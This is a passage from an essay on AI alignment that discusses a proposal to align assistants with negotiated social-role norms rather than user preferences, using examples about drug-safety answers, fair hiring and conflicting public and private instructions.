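Wu links the unreliability of ratings to a broader argument that preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton propose aligning AI systems with norms suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. They argue that the people a system affects should negotiate and agree on these norms.

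The developer would then ask whether a good assistant in that role should give the frank drug answer, rather than whether most raters like it. The norms might say that an assistant gives accurate safety information to adults, doesn't encourage drug use and tells people when to call an ambulance. Raters would check whether the answer meets these norms. The developer wouldn't need to find out whether the 15 switchers privately approve of frankness, because their approval would no longer determine whether the assistant should give the answer.

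The approach also deals well with the case of Otto, the manager who discriminates when nobody is checking. An assistant that helps with hiring would follow norms of fair treatment, so it would refuse to copy his unobserved decisions, no matter how consistent they were.

But people have to agree on the norms, and they negotiate in front of one another. In a public meeting, a parent might demand that the assistant refuse all questions about drugs, but privately hope it would answer if their own child were in danger. Someone like Vera, who lives under a dictatorship, might publicly support a norm against criticising the government. The organisers would still have to decide whether people should debate in public, vote in secret or do both, and what to do if the results differ.

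Raters who check responses against the norms will also have an audience. They need some judgement to apply "accurate" and much more to apply "doesn't encourage drug use". A team could compare anonymous and reviewed answers here too. The results should be easier to interpret, because the raters would share a standard and the team could check disputed cases against it.

Norms also leave many decisions to the user. There is no one correct way for an assistant to spend Ines's 100 euros, and under a sensible norm it would respect her wishes. But if she tells it in front of her friends to donate the money, then writes to it privately that night to cancel, this norm doesn't settle which instruction it should follow. A more detailed norm could, for example, require the assistant to treat her latest instruction as final, or to ask her to confirm any large gift the next day. Neither rule requires assuming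 that her private message shows what she really wants.
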